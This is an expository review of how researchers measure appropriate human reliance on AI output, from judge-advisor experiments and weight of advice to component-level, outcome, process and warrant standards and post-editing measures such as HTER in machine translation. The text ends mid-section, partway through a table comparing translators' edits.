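# Appropriate reliance on AI output that is neither simply right nor simply wrong

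## Measuring reliance when answers are right or wrong

Appropriate reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means using AI output as much as it deserves, by some stated standard. The output may be a diagnosis, a translation, a block of code or a paragraph of advice. People overrely on a system when they keep output they should have changed or rejected, and underrely on it when they discard output worth keeping. In earlier work on automation, Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, distinguished misuse, where people rely on automation in ways that violate its critical assumptions, from disuse, where people reject its capabilities.

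Most research since then has measured reliance against ground truth, an independent record of the right answer. The researcher knows which pieces of AI advice are right and counts how often people accept wrong advice or reject right advice. This method is precise and has produced a large experimental literature, but it depends on conditions that much of what people now ask of AI does not meet.

### Trust and reliance

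Reliance is what a person does with an output, whether they adopt, edit or ignore it. Trust is their expectation that the system will serve them well. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a bank advisor. A client may distrust the advisor but still conclude that following the advice is the best available choice, or trust the advisor in general but decide that a particular recommendation is wrong.

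People can rely on an AI even when they report little trust in it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who received feedback rated an unhelpful assistant's reliability at 2.5 on a 7-point scale, yet followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) cited hallucinations, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics as reasons not to trust AI, but still relied on it heavily, partly because asking an AI carries fewer social barriers than asking a human expert. Trust and reliance are still loosely related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a trust questionnaire correlated with following the AI's recommendations at r = 0.425, which leaves about four fifths of the variation in behaviour unexplained.

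A questionnaire cannot replace observing what people do. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with a system's reliability on the task at hand. Even calibrated trust does not guarantee appropriate reliance, because a reliable system still makes mistakes on particular cases.

### The judge-advisor experiment

If a person's final answer matches the AI's, the AI may have persuaded them, or they may have thought so all along. Psychologists who studied human advice had already solved this problem with the judge-advisor experiment. The "judge" answers a question alone, sees the "advisor's" answer, and then answers again. The difference between the judge's two answers measures the effect of the advice.

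*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a current version with AI as the advisor. Participants read a profile of a person, make a yes-or-no prediction and rate their confidence. They then see the AI's prediction with an explanation in plain language. To check that they read the explanation, they are asked to pick out the features that the AI highlighted. Finally, they predict again. Most studies in the field use this design. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance and found that 20 had people answer before they saw the advice.

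Such an experiment yields two simple statistics, both of which *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) used in a study of multiple-choice logic questions. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the AI's answer. It therefore excludes matches where the person had already chosen that answer before seeing the advice.

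For numerical answers there is a finer measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that two cities are 400 km apart, sees an advised figure of 500 km, and settles on 430. They moved 30 of the 100 km towards the advice, so their weight of advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people. Participants moved 32% of the way towards advisors whose description suggested low quality, 37% towards neutral ones and 48% towards those whose description suggested high quality. Averaging two independent, well-meant estimates, which means a weight of 0.5, usually gets closer to the truth than one estimate alone, so most of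 these people probably moved too little.

The average weight can mislead because it can hide different behaviors. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, point out that a mean of 0.3 could come from someone who always moves 30% of the way toward the advice, or from someone who ignores it 70% of the time and adopts it fully the other 30%. The formula is also unstable when the advice is close to the first guess, because the denominator approaches zero and a small revision can produce a very large weight. For this reason, the forecasting study *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) dropped cases where the gap was less than five units and limited the remaining weights to between 0 and 1. The resulting weight for a personal AI was 0.41, while a model fitted to the same type of round gave an estimate of 0.55.

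All three measures record how much people moved. None of them contains any information about whether they should have.

### The four outcomes

Ground truth supplies the missing half. If the advice is either right or wrong, and the person either takes it or refuses it, there are four possibilities:

| | Person takes the advice | Person refuses the advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
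| AI is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate self-reliance |

Schemmer and colleagues object to filling in this table from final answers alone, since the top left cell would then include every case in which the AI confirmed what the person already believed. They use the judge-advisor sequence to keep only the cases in which the person's first answer differs from the advice. From these they calculate two ratios, each running from 0 to 1. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept their answer when it was right and the AI was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues use the two ratios together as their measure and do not merge them into one score.

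An invented example shows what the pair adds. Ana and Ben each answer the same 20 yes-or-no questions, see the AI's answers, and answer again. The AI is right on 15 questions, and Ana and Ben each first answer 13 correctly. On ten questions their first answer matches the AI's (nine right, one wrong), and they keep it. On the other ten they disagree with the AI, which is right on six and wrong on four. Each switches to the AI's answer on six of these ten.

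| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when the AI is right (6 cases) | 5 | 3 |
| Switches when the AI is wrong (4 cases) | 1 | 3 |
| Agreement fraction | 16/20 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Switch fraction | 6/10 = 60% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Relative AI reliance | 5/6 = 83% | 3/6 = 50% |
| Relative self-reliance | 3/4 = 75% | 1/4 = 25% |
| Final answers right | 17/20 | 13/20 |

Ana and Ben agree with the AI equally often and switch to its answers equally often, but Ana ends up with more right answers than the AI alone, while Ben ends up with the same number he started with. A person outscores the AI when they reject more wrong advice than right advice. Ana rejects three wrong answers and one right one, so she scores 17, two more than the AI's 15. Ben rejects one wrong answer and three right ones, so he scores 13, two fewer than the AI.

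Real data show the same pattern less clearly. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, with advice from a classifier. Half of the participants also saw which words had influenced the classifier. These explanations raised relative AI reliance from 29.59% to 38.87%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, while relative self-reliance barely changed (71.87% against 69.45%). The explanations seem to have helped people accept good advice without making them more likely to accept bad advice, though final accuracy was close to chance in both groups, at 54% and 56%.

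A single score would have hidden that pattern, and in another study a single score made an interface look better than it was. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the share of appropriate decisions rose from 61.8% to 66.9% as the display gave participants more information about the advice, but participants got no better at telling good advice from bad. The share rose because they followed the AI more often. The AI was right on 75% of trials, so a participant who accepted all its advice without reading it would have scored 75%. Over the whole study, participants overrode the AI on 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice.

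Even when researchers know the right answers, they do not all classify behaviour the same way. According to Raees and Papangelis, if a person starts out wrong, receives the same wrong answer from the AI, and stays wrong, the older and simpler scheme counts this as overreliance, while the scheme of Schemmer and colleagues leaves it out. Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice also changes the task. They may become more attached to their own answer, or think harder about the advice than they would at work, so Schemmer and colleagues call their measure an approximation of real behaviour. Better experiments can reduce these measurement problems, but open-ended output raises a different kind of problem.

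### Where the method stops working

The position paper *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) explains that the older measures fail for large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly because of how people use them. A user asks, reads, objects, rephrases and asks again, and the model may shape how the user frames the problem long before it recommends anything. There is no single decision point and often no unaided first answer, which both switch fraction and weight of advice require. Researchers could ask people to write an essay before they see the AI's, but few people use a chatbot that way.

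The second difficulty is that people may use only part of a text. They may keep its structure and rewrite every sentence, or trust an answer's general direction but doubt one of its facts. Liao's lecture slides, *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*, place several such behaviours between complete adoption and complete rejection, down to taking inspiration from a theme. Ibrahim and colleagues show that the same difficulty arises even when the user is choosing between option A and option B. An LLM may argue for both, or recommend A with a weak argument and little confidence. If a user accepts its argument for A but picks B, agreement and switch fraction can't show whether the user relied on it. Weight of advice can't be used either, because it requires numerical answers rather than arguments.

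To simplify the discussion, Lee and See treated reliance as something people switch on or off, though they conceded that it "is not a simple binary process." This simplification suits a classifier that outputs one label, but when the output is a two-page memo, it leaves out most of what the reader did.

The last part of the diagnosis is that success depends on context. Relationship advice and career guidance have no benchmark like the tests a program passes or fails. Liao gives the example of a cover letter written by an LLM. The applicant wants it to persuade, the employer wants it to be truthful and open about its origin, and rival applicants care whether using an LLM is fair. Whether the applicant relied on the LLM appropriately depends on whose standard applies.

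A researcher can calculate agreement and switch fraction without knowing the correct answer, as the example of Ana and Ben shows, although Ibrahim and colleagues write in their position paper that both measures presume a known truth. The researcher does need the correct answer to judge whether the resulting number is good or bad. With open-ended output, it is therefore hard to say how much a person relied on it, and also hard to say how much they should have. Counting the edits between draft and final text helps only with the first problem. Ibrahim and colleagues try to address the second by proposing to judge reliance by its outcomes for the user.

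In *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a synthesis of about 50 papers, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu found that most studies, if not all, assume that the truth is known and that an output is either fully right or fully wrong. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) likewise describes the field as still mainly scoring whether users adopt correct or incorrect outputs. Researchers can use records of real conversations to study reliance outside the laboratory, but, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes, these records show what users say next and reveal little about their beliefs and later decisions.

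### Four ways a yes-or-no truth can be missing

"No ground truth" covers several different situations, and a remedy for one may be useless for another.

AI output sometimes mixes sound and faulty parts, mainly in drafts for clinicians and code suggestions for programmers. A note of a medical visit may contain nine correct findings and a tenth that is made up, and a code suggestion may need one line changed. Accepting the whole output is then neither right nor wrong, although each component (a part that can be judged separately) may still be right or wrong.

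In other tasks, such as translation, replying to patients and writing essays, many different outputs would be acceptable. Two good translators word the same passage differently, and so do two good doctors replying to the same patient. A difference from the reference text therefore doesn't prove that an output is wrong, and an edit may only reflect the editor's taste.

Researchers can impose an answer key on an open-ended task, but the key may mark workable answers as wrong. *Tailored to you* (2026) asked people to list uses for a paperclip and offered 20 AI suggestions, ten of which it classed as impossible. It measured overreliance as the number of impossible uses a participant submitted. This score is clear, but the list of impossible uses includes replacing a compass needle, which a straightened steel paperclip can do once magnetised. A participant who knew this and submitted it would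 have counted as overreliant, even though the task tested inventiveness.

A third possibility is that the right answer depends on the person's values or on later events. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the point about values for personal and moral advice, where there may be no single objectively correct answer. For example, whether someone should leave a job depends on what they want from work and on how the new job goes. Later events can settle some questions. Researchers can compare a stock forecast with the actual price, or check whether code from an AI agent is still in use months later. Personal decisions are harder to assess because nobody observes how the other choice would have turned out.

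Finally, an answer may be right or wrong even though the user cannot check it. A long proof, for example, is valid or invalid whether or not its reader can follow it. Sometimes the researcher can check, and the four outcomes still work as a scoring scheme, though the user has to act without seeing the score. In the hardest case the researcher cannot check either, so nobody can say which row of the table a piece of advice belongs in, even though it does belong in one.

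## Standards for reliance on output that is partly right

Suppose an AI drafts a grant application for a small charity, and 16 of the draft's 20 factual statements are correct. Two staff members, Chloe and Dan, each edit a copy. Chloe corrects the four wrong statements. Dan leaves those in place and rewrites four correct statements so vaguely that their facts are lost. Both have rewritten 20% of the statements, so a measure of how much they edited gives them the same score, even though only Chloe's edits made the application more accurate.

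A standard for appropriate reliance should distinguish Chloe's reliance from Dan's. Researchers have suggested looking at the parts of the draft, the result of the application, how each person checked, and each person's grounds for keeping a statement. Some doubt that reliance can be measured on a single scale.

### Counting sound and faulty parts

The most direct standard applies the four outcomes of the yes-or-no experiments to each component. Ibrahim and colleagues list component-level acceptance among their proposed measures for partly right output, though they give no formula. Two ratios express the idea:

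overreliance = faulty components kept / faulty components in the draft

underreliance = sound components removed / sound components in the draft

| | Chloe | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Statements rewritten | 4/20 = 20% | 4/20 = 20% |
| Overreliance | 0/4 = 0% | 4/4 = 100% |
| Underreliance | 0/16 = 0% | 4/16 = 25% |

As in the yes-or-no experiments, a researcher has to read the two ratios together. A colleague who submits the draft unread scores 100% on overreliance and 0% on underreliance, and one who deletes everything scores the reverse.

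To calculate the ratios, a researcher needs the draft, the final text, a rule for dividing the draft into components, and a competent judge to label each one. *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs* (2025) formalizes the division by treating a response as an ordered set of parts, which may be sentences or steps of reasoning. A response can also have only one part.

The choice of unit affects the score. Suppose only the year is wrong in the sentence "The centre opened in 2014 and serves 300 families in Leeds". An editor who deletes the whole sentence has made no mistake if the unit is the sentence, but has removed two correct facts if the unit is the single fact. The researcher also needs rules for scoring edits. Rewording a correct statement without changing its meaning should not count as removing it. Replacing one error with another should count as keeping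 an error, because the funder still reads something false.

The two ratios don't count omissions. If the funder asks for a safeguarding policy and the draft never mentions one, the gap is not among the 20 statements, and Chloe still scores 0% on both. A third ratio can measure the share of the draft's omissions that the editor leaves unfilled. Calculating it requires a list of what a complete application would contain, which takes more work than labelling the statements already in the draft.

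The measure should also account for severity, because the two ratios count a wrong budget total the same as a wrong street name. Suppose the wrong budget total has a weight of 10 and each of the other three errors has a weight of 1. An editor who corrects the three small errors but misses the budget leaves 25% of the errors but 77% of the weight. An editor who corrects only the budget leaves 75% of the errors but 23% of the weight. Because weighting reverses the editors' ranking, a study should report who set the weights and include the unweighted figures. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) allows for differences in severity in the yes-or-no setting by using a payoff, which scores the recommendation a person follows against the truth.

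The most serious objection is that an answer can be unsound as a whole even when each of its parts is sound. All 20 statements could be true without supporting the sum the charity asks for. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that an LLM's output is often fluent and factually accurate but has gaps in its logic. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) points out that methods that split an answer into small facts and verify each one separately do not assess the answer as a whole. Its own scheme classifies whole answers and distinguishes correct answers with valid extra detail from correct answers with made-up detail.

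A researcher can answer this objection by labeling the reasoning as a component too. The step from the listed costs to the requested sum, for example, could be labeled as a twenty-first item. This works for arguments and calculations, where a competent judge can say whether a step follows. It works less well for tone or persuasiveness, on which good judges differ, and it doesn't work at all when nobody can label the parts.

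### Judging by the result

Ibrahim and colleagues propose a standard that needs no labels for the parts. They define the terms by whether the user achieved the desired outcome:

| | User achieves the goal | User does not achieve the goal |
|---|---|---|
| User relies on the AI | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| User does not rely on the AI | No term given | Underreliance, if only relying would have achieved it |

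Reliance can be judged by its outcome, which may be a finished piece of work or, in personal matters, the user's well-being. The data are records of completed tasks, surveys and later follow-up. This standard suits tasks with many acceptable outputs. If the goal is to win a grant, a researcher does not have to decide which of two good opening paragraphs is right.

The definitions still require a yes or no on whether the user relied on the AI. Chloe kept 16 statements and corrected 4, so it is unclear which row she belongs in. The definitions also treat underreliance and overreliance differently. A user who did not rely on the AI counts as underreliant only if relying on it would have achieved the goal, but one who did rely on it counts as overreliant whenever the goal was missed, even if nothing could have achieved it.

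The main difficulty is luck. Suppose that the funder runs out of money and rejects Chloe's application, while a hurried reviewer overlooks Dan's four errors and approves his. Judged by outcome, if both relied on the AI, Chloe overrelied and Dan relied appropriately. The judgment of Dan would change if an auditor found the wrong budget total a year later, but that finding would not appear in a study that ended with the funder's decision. Ibrahim and colleagues recognise this problem and ask for the timing of follow-up to match the task, immediate for factual questions but days or weeks later for advice and planning. A harder problem is that, to call someone underreliant, a researcher has to know what would have happened if that person had used the AI, which nobody sees.

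If a researcher randomly assigned several hundred applicants to write with or without AI, luck would tend to even out between the groups, and the results of the group without AI would be roughly what the others would have achieved alone. The researcher could then tell whether access to the AI improved results on average, but not whether Dan relied on it too much.

Another reply is to judge the decision by what a person could expect when making it. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) separates outcome-graded reliance, which is appropriate if the AI's recommendation turns out to be correct, from strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate if the AI can be expected to do better than the person. Judging reliance by whether the recommendation was correct is open to the same objection as judging it by whether a grant was won, because both become known only afterwards.

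Judging the strategy removes the effect of luck, but it can be too lenient. If the AI gets 80% of such statements right and Dan would get 70% right unaided, deferring on the whole draft counts as a good strategy, even though four errors remain and a quick look at the charity's accounts would have exposed one of them. To decide whether that look was worth the effort, we have to assess how he checked the draft.

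### Checking in proportion to the stakes

Under a process standard, reliance is appropriate if the person's checking was proportionate to the stakes and to the likelihood of error. Ibrahim and colleagues point in this direction when they write that heavy reliance with little verification may signal overreliance even where the usual measures look fine. A simple rule makes "proportionate" more exact. A check is worthwhile if

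*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that the statement is faulty, *d* the probability that the check would catch the fault, *L* the loss from letting it through, and *c* the cost of the check.

In the charity's draft, *p* is 4/20, or 0.2. Suppose each check takes 10 minutes and catches nine faults in ten. If a wrong budget total would create 600 minutes of later work, the expected saving from checking it is 0.2 × 0.9 × 600 = 108 minutes, far more than the 10 minutes the check takes. If a wrong street name would create only 20 minutes of work, the expected saving is 3.6 minutes, so checking it wastes time. Someone who checks the total but not the street name has relied appropriately, even if the street name turns out to be wrong.

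*PA-User* (2026) builds a similar rule into simulated readers, which accept, verify or discard each item depending on their trust in it, the stakes and how much effort they have left. The stakes range from 0 to 1, with medicine at 0.95, finance at 0.85 and simple everyday explanations at 0.20. If all the stakes are zero, the readers accept everything. The simulation shows that the standard can be stated precisely, but it provides no evidence about how people behave.

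For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 and included an open question about checking. Of the 890 usable answers, 75% reported checking at least sometimes, and 24% reported checking rarely or never. Comparing the output with other sources was mentioned in 25% of answers. Some respondents skipped checks on unimportant tasks, which a proportionate standard allows. Others skipped them because they trusted the AI or felt that checking defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time. Eleven percent said they checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues warn that this habit may miss errors that are hard to spot, and a plausible but wrong budget total is an error of that kind.

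In the same month, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 Americans who used AI at least monthly. Of these, 94.7% verified AI answers some but not all of the time, 3.9% never did, and 1.4% always did. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 13% of responses were "always". The different questions probably explain much of the gap. Warren and colleagues asked how often people used each of seven methods, while Kelley and colleagues let people answer in their own words, which makes it easy to write "I always check". When asked why they double-checked, 38.9% of Warren and colleagues' respondents chose high stakes, and 58.5% chose wanting accurate information for themselves.

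Willingness to check may also fade quickly. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) tested CoSLR, a system that drafts literature reviews and stops at mandatory checkpoints for a researcher's approval. After about 15 minutes of use, 63 participants rated how far they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". Twenty-two gave a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5, 22 were neutral, and 19 gave a low rating. Islam and colleagues conclude that about a third would accept unverified summaries. But the question was about trust, and no participant completed a full review, so the study doesn't show how many of the 22 would skip the checks in a review published under their own name. Islam and colleagues suggest making checkpoints more demanding where a mistake would do more harm. For example, a researcher might have to open a cited source before excluding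 a study, but only click to approve a minor step.

To apply a process standard, researchers need estimates of the stakes and the error rate, and records of what people checked, such as the sources they opened, the questions they asked and the answers they revised. Few studies collect such records. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates skepticism (seeing that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance. Of the 18 studies it tabulates, nearly all measure reliance, but only six examine verification and two skepticism. None of them varied the subject matter to see whether people scrutinise riskier content more closely.

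Warren and colleagues have since tried something close to that by showing 5,151 people one chatbot answer each, about gardening, mathematics or medicine. People were skeptical of the medical answers no matter which label they saw about the AI's confidence or sources. Under a proportionate standard, people should be more skeptical about medicine than about gardening, but the experiment recorded opinions of the chatbot, not whether anyone checked an answer.

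The strongest objection to this standard is that a person can check diligently and still judge badly. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), university students strongly endorsed verification but reported less growth in their ability to judge whether an output was accurate. One student checked calculations by hand and another ran the code. A third took agreement between AI tools as confirmation, although several tools can share the same mistake. If Dan had spent an hour on the draft before rewriting the wrong four statements, his effort would have looked proportionate, but his overreliance would still have been 100%.

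Blanchard and colleagues partly reply to this by separating attempted from successful verification. A study can record both how much someone checked and whether the checks found anything, for example by planting errors. Measuring success again requires knowing which statements are faulty, so the process standard needs component labels to assess the quality of checking. Without them, a study can identify people who did not check, but not people who checked and missed the errors.

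### Good grounds for relying

In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) ask whether a particular user has adequate grounds for relying on a particular output. They draw on philosophical work about testimony, the knowledge that people get from what others tell them. A good informant is competent and gives listeners what they need to judge whether to believe the claim. They turn this idea into three conditions for AI systems.

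Their condition of epistemic humility requires a system to make its limits clear when the user is deciding whether to rely on it, and to keep doing so when the user asks again. They illustrate its absence with *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American case in which lawyers filed a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether the decisions were real, it said they were. Improving the first answer would not meet the condition if the system still confirmed false claims when asked.

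Epistemic access means that the user can inspect the evidence for a claim and challenge it. A list of sources does not guarantee this. Karnatak and colleagues cite an evaluation by Magesh and colleagues (2025) of three legal research tools that link their answers to sources. The versions tested hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of queries, and some of these responses cited a real source that did not support the claim. A lawyer can quickly discover that a case doesn't exist, but checking whether a real case supports the claim takes much longer.

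The remaining condition, resistance to epistemic injustice, requires a system to take users and affected people seriously as sources of knowledge, whatever their status. IatroBench, a benchmark, gave models the same clinical problem framed either as a patient's question or as a physician's consultation. Across five models, the guidance was more complete for the physician's version. A patient who reads a cautious referral cannot tell that the model would have told a doctor more.

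Karnatak and colleagues do not let strength on one condition make up for weakness on another. Under an average score, a system could count as trustworthy because it cites sources well, even if it overstates its confidence throughout. They therefore ask evaluators to report the three conditions separately and compare each with a threshold that depends on the risks.

This standard distinguishes people whose behaviour looks identical. Suppose three colleagues all keep the charity's 16 sound statements. One keeps them because accepting is easiest, which Karnatak and colleagues call uninformed deference. Another keeps them after tracing them to the accounts, which is informed deference. A third keeps them because the AI has marked them "high confidence", although the label has no connection with accuracy. Karnatak and colleagues consider this misinformed deference especially damaging because the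 person may be paying close attention to the wrong signal. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users, one of whom similarly took high confidence to mean that the AI had already verified its answer. Merely slowing such a person down would not help. Karnatak and colleagues recommend "calibrated friction", meaning prompts that become more demanding as the risk rises and direct people to better evidence, such as whether the sources agree.

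The main objection is that nobody can yet measure warrant. Karnatak and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no validated instrument for doing so, and that deciding what counts as adequate often takes judgement in context. Their conditions also cover only what a system offers and leave out what a user does with it. If the AI linked all 20 statements to reliable records and Dan opened none of them, the system might meet the conditions while Dan kept four errors that he could easily have found.

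Parts of the framework can still be tested. Karnatak and colleagues describe one such test, in which researchers would give working lawyers a realistic amount of time and see whether they can tell which citations support the claims. To judge Dan, researchers would also need to know what he looked at and why he kept each statement. Even then, a person can be warranted in keeping an inaccurate statement, for example after tracing a figure to an official register that happens to be wrong. Researchers who only count components would record this as overreliance, which is useful for judging the application but unfair to the person.

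### Patterns of behaviour instead of one scale

All these standards assume that a person can rely on an AI too much, too little or about the right amount. In *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, Hossain and Nawmi (2026) reject that assumption for student writing. They argue that an essay offers no signal of correctness to score reliance against, and that the effects on learning depend on how students use the tool. They therefore treat reliance as a set of distinct patterns.

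Hossain and Nawmi's questionnaire has 20 items, each rated from 1 to 7, and covers four types of reliance on AI. Strategic reliance means planning one's use of AI and evaluating its output. Instrumental reliance means handing over limited tasks, such as rephrasing a sentence. Dependent reliance means handing over most of the work and accepting the output with little question. Dialogic reliance means developing ideas through repeated exchanges with the AI. The researchers gave the questionnaire to 382 undergraduates at one American university and interviewed 14 of them.

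The students' answers fitted five patterns better than four, because planning and evaluating were separate habits. Students rated themselves much higher on critical evaluation (5.11 on average) than on deliberate, planned use (3.54). Critical evaluation was almost unrelated to dependent reliance (r = −0.09). If the two were opposite ends of one scale, the correlation should be strongly negative. Students who said they check more were not noticeably less likely to say they hand over most of their writing.

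The evidence that students have more than one pattern of reliance is stronger than the evidence that there are exactly five. Instrumental and dialogic reliance correlated at 0.77, so students who report one usually report the other, although a model that merged them fitted the data much worse. The interviews also give a reason not to sort students into types, since all 14 interviewees mixed several patterns, depending on the task. Those who described dependent reliance described it only as a past habit, which may mean that they had changed or that they were reluctant to admit it. One student limited AI use out of fear after a disputed accusation of cheating, and the questionnaire might count that as deliberate planning.

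This approach requires only a questionnaire, so researchers do not have to label statements as sound or faulty. But it describes how people rely on AI without establishing whether they do so appropriately. Chloe and Dan could both sincerely agree that they verify facts against authoritative sources, and they would then receive high scores for critical evaluation.

Hossain and Nawmi can reply that they set out to identify patterns, and that researchers can then find out which ones do harm. Their data do not yet show which ones do. Dependent reliance correlated with greater confidence in writing with AI (r = 0.64), but the students were rating the help they felt they got, not their ability to write without it. To show that one pattern is better than another, researchers would have to compare the patterns using independent measures of writing or learning.

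## Post-editing of machine translation

Post-editing means correcting a machine translation by hand. Translation agencies use it because correcting a draft usually takes less time than translating from scratch, and researchers studied it long before chatbots existed. Researchers can find out how people rely on the machine without a questionnaire, by logging each keystroke and comparing the draft with the final text.

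### Time, keystrokes and thought

Most studies follow Hans Krings, who distinguished three kinds of effort in *Repairing Texts* (2001). Temporal effort is the time the work takes. Technical effort is the physical work of changing the text. Cognitive effort is the thinking involved in finding a problem and deciding what to do about it.

Time seems the easiest part of post-editing effort to record, since software can note when a translator opens and finishes a sentence. But the log doesn't show whether the translator was thinking or taking a break. In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021) timed English-Czech translators and capped thinking time at ten seconds per word, because one recorded time was 1,482 seconds for a single word. To measure technical effort, researchers count keystrokes or compare the machine output with the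 edited text. They can't log thinking directly, so they track where translators' eyes rest or count pauses in typing, often those longer than a second.

Measures of post-editing effort do not always change together. In Ahsan, Mujadia and Sharma (2021), *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction*, ten professionals translated 200 sentences from news articles, alternating between translating from scratch and editing machine drafts. They produced 979 words per hour with a draft and 359 without, a time saving of 63%. Keystrokes fell by 59%, and pauses fell from 31 to 12 per sentence. The average pause was about 12% longer with a draft, though this difference could be due to chance. The drafts may have removed many small decisions about phrasing and left the harder ones.

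These figures cover nine people because Ahsan and colleagues removed a tenth, who had accepted 68% of the machine's sentences unchanged, almost three times the next highest share. That makes sense in a study of effort, but this participant would be the most useful one to examine in a study of reliance. Among the other nine, two who left 20% and 25% of sentences unchanged worked about five times as fast as when they translated from scratch, while the one who edited every sentence worked 7% slower than from scratch. So a large time saving may reflect good drafts, careless editing or both. Five judges compared 47 pairs of translations and found no clear difference in quality between post-editing and translating from scratch, but that sample is too small to show whether the fastest translators missed more errors.

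### Edit distance and HTER

Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the draft into the final text. The version that translation researchers use most is the Human-targeted Translation Edit Rate (HTER), which Snover and colleagues introduced in 2006. It also allows shifts, so that moving a phrase to another place counts as one edit:

HTER = smallest number of edits that turns the draft into the corrected text / words in the corrected text

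Suppose a German notice gives a clinic's opening time as "halb acht", which means half past seven. The machine translates the notice as "The clinic opens at half past eight, and patients can already call up earlier." A translator changes "eight" to "seven" and deletes "already" and "up". That makes three edits, and the corrected sentence has 12 words, so HTER is 3/12 = 0.25. Some studies multiply by 100 and would report 25.

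"Human-targeted" means comparing the draft with a corrected version of itself. Comparing it with an independent translation would count every legitimate difference in wording as an error. For *Estimating post-editing effort* (Scarton, Forcada and colleagues, 2019), five professionals each corrected the same 1,047 passages of English-Spanish machine translation. On average, the drafts were 0.57 edits per word from independent translations but 0.29 from the corrected versions. Some of that gap consists of acceptable alternatives, but some may also come from translators keeping wording that they would never have chosen themselves.

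HTER is an imperfect measure of editing effort. An editor who tries three phrasings and then restores the machine's wording gets a score of 0. In the English-Hindi study, HTER correlated at 0.70 with keystrokes, 0.54 with time and 0.49 with the number of pauses, so it accounted for less than a third of the variation in time. HTER also depends on the editor. The five professionals edited identical drafts, but their average scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.32.

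The score also doesn't measure how much an error matters. Scarton and colleagues give the example of a product review in which the machine dropped the "not" from advice not to buy. Restoring it takes one edit, which is fewer than it takes to tidy a clumsy sentence that readers would have understood.

### The same documents in six languages

Studies of single language pairs are hard to compare because the texts, tools and instructions differ. *DivEMT* (Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues, 2022) held these constant. Eighteen professionals, three for each target language, translated the same English documents into Arabic, Dutch, Italian, Turkish, Ukrainian or Vietnamese. Each translated some documents from scratch and corrected machine translations of the others, some from Google Translate and the rest from mBART-50, a weaker open model. They did not know that there were two systems. The table gives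 median speeds in English words per minute, with the median gain over translating from scratch in brackets.

| Target language | From scratch | Correcting Google Translate | Correcting mBART-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 13.1 | 21.7 (+84%) | 16.3 (+10%) |
| Dutch | 13.6 | 28.7 (+119%) | 21.7 (+61%) |
| Italian | 8.8 | 18.6 (+96%) | 15.6 (+95%) |
| Turkish | 17.9 | 25.5 (+34%) | 21.0 (+12%) |
| Ukrainian | 8.0 | 12.3 (+71%) | 9.8 (+14%) |
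| Vietnamese | 10.2 | 13.0 (+32%) | 11.1 (+23%) |

Post-editing was faster than translating from scratch in every language, but the gain ranged from 10% to 119%. The amount of editing, measured by HTER, also varied. Ukrainian translators edited the most with both systems, and every language needed more edits with mBART-50 than with Google Translate. Some of this variation comes from differences between the languages, since those less related to English or with more complex word forms generally needed more correction. Some may also come from individual habits, since each language had only three translators. Four of the 18 translators felt that post-editing was slower, although the logs recorded gains for everyone.

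Translators into Dutch and Italian left about 25% of Google Translate's sentences untouched, compared with about 3% for Ukrainian and Vietnamese. Sarti and colleagues call the untouched sentences "errorless", but they did not assess the quality of the final texts, and the logs record only that a translator changed nothing. The Dutch translators may have had better drafts or been easier to satisfy. Someone would have to check the untouched sentences against the English to know which.

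### Why a low score is ambiguous

Four translators could correct the clinic's notice like this:

| What the translator does | Edits | HTER | Opening time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the time and leaves the clumsy English | 1 | 0.07 | Right |
| Tidies the English and misses the time | 2 | 0.17 | Wrong |
| Does both | 3 | 0.25 | Right |
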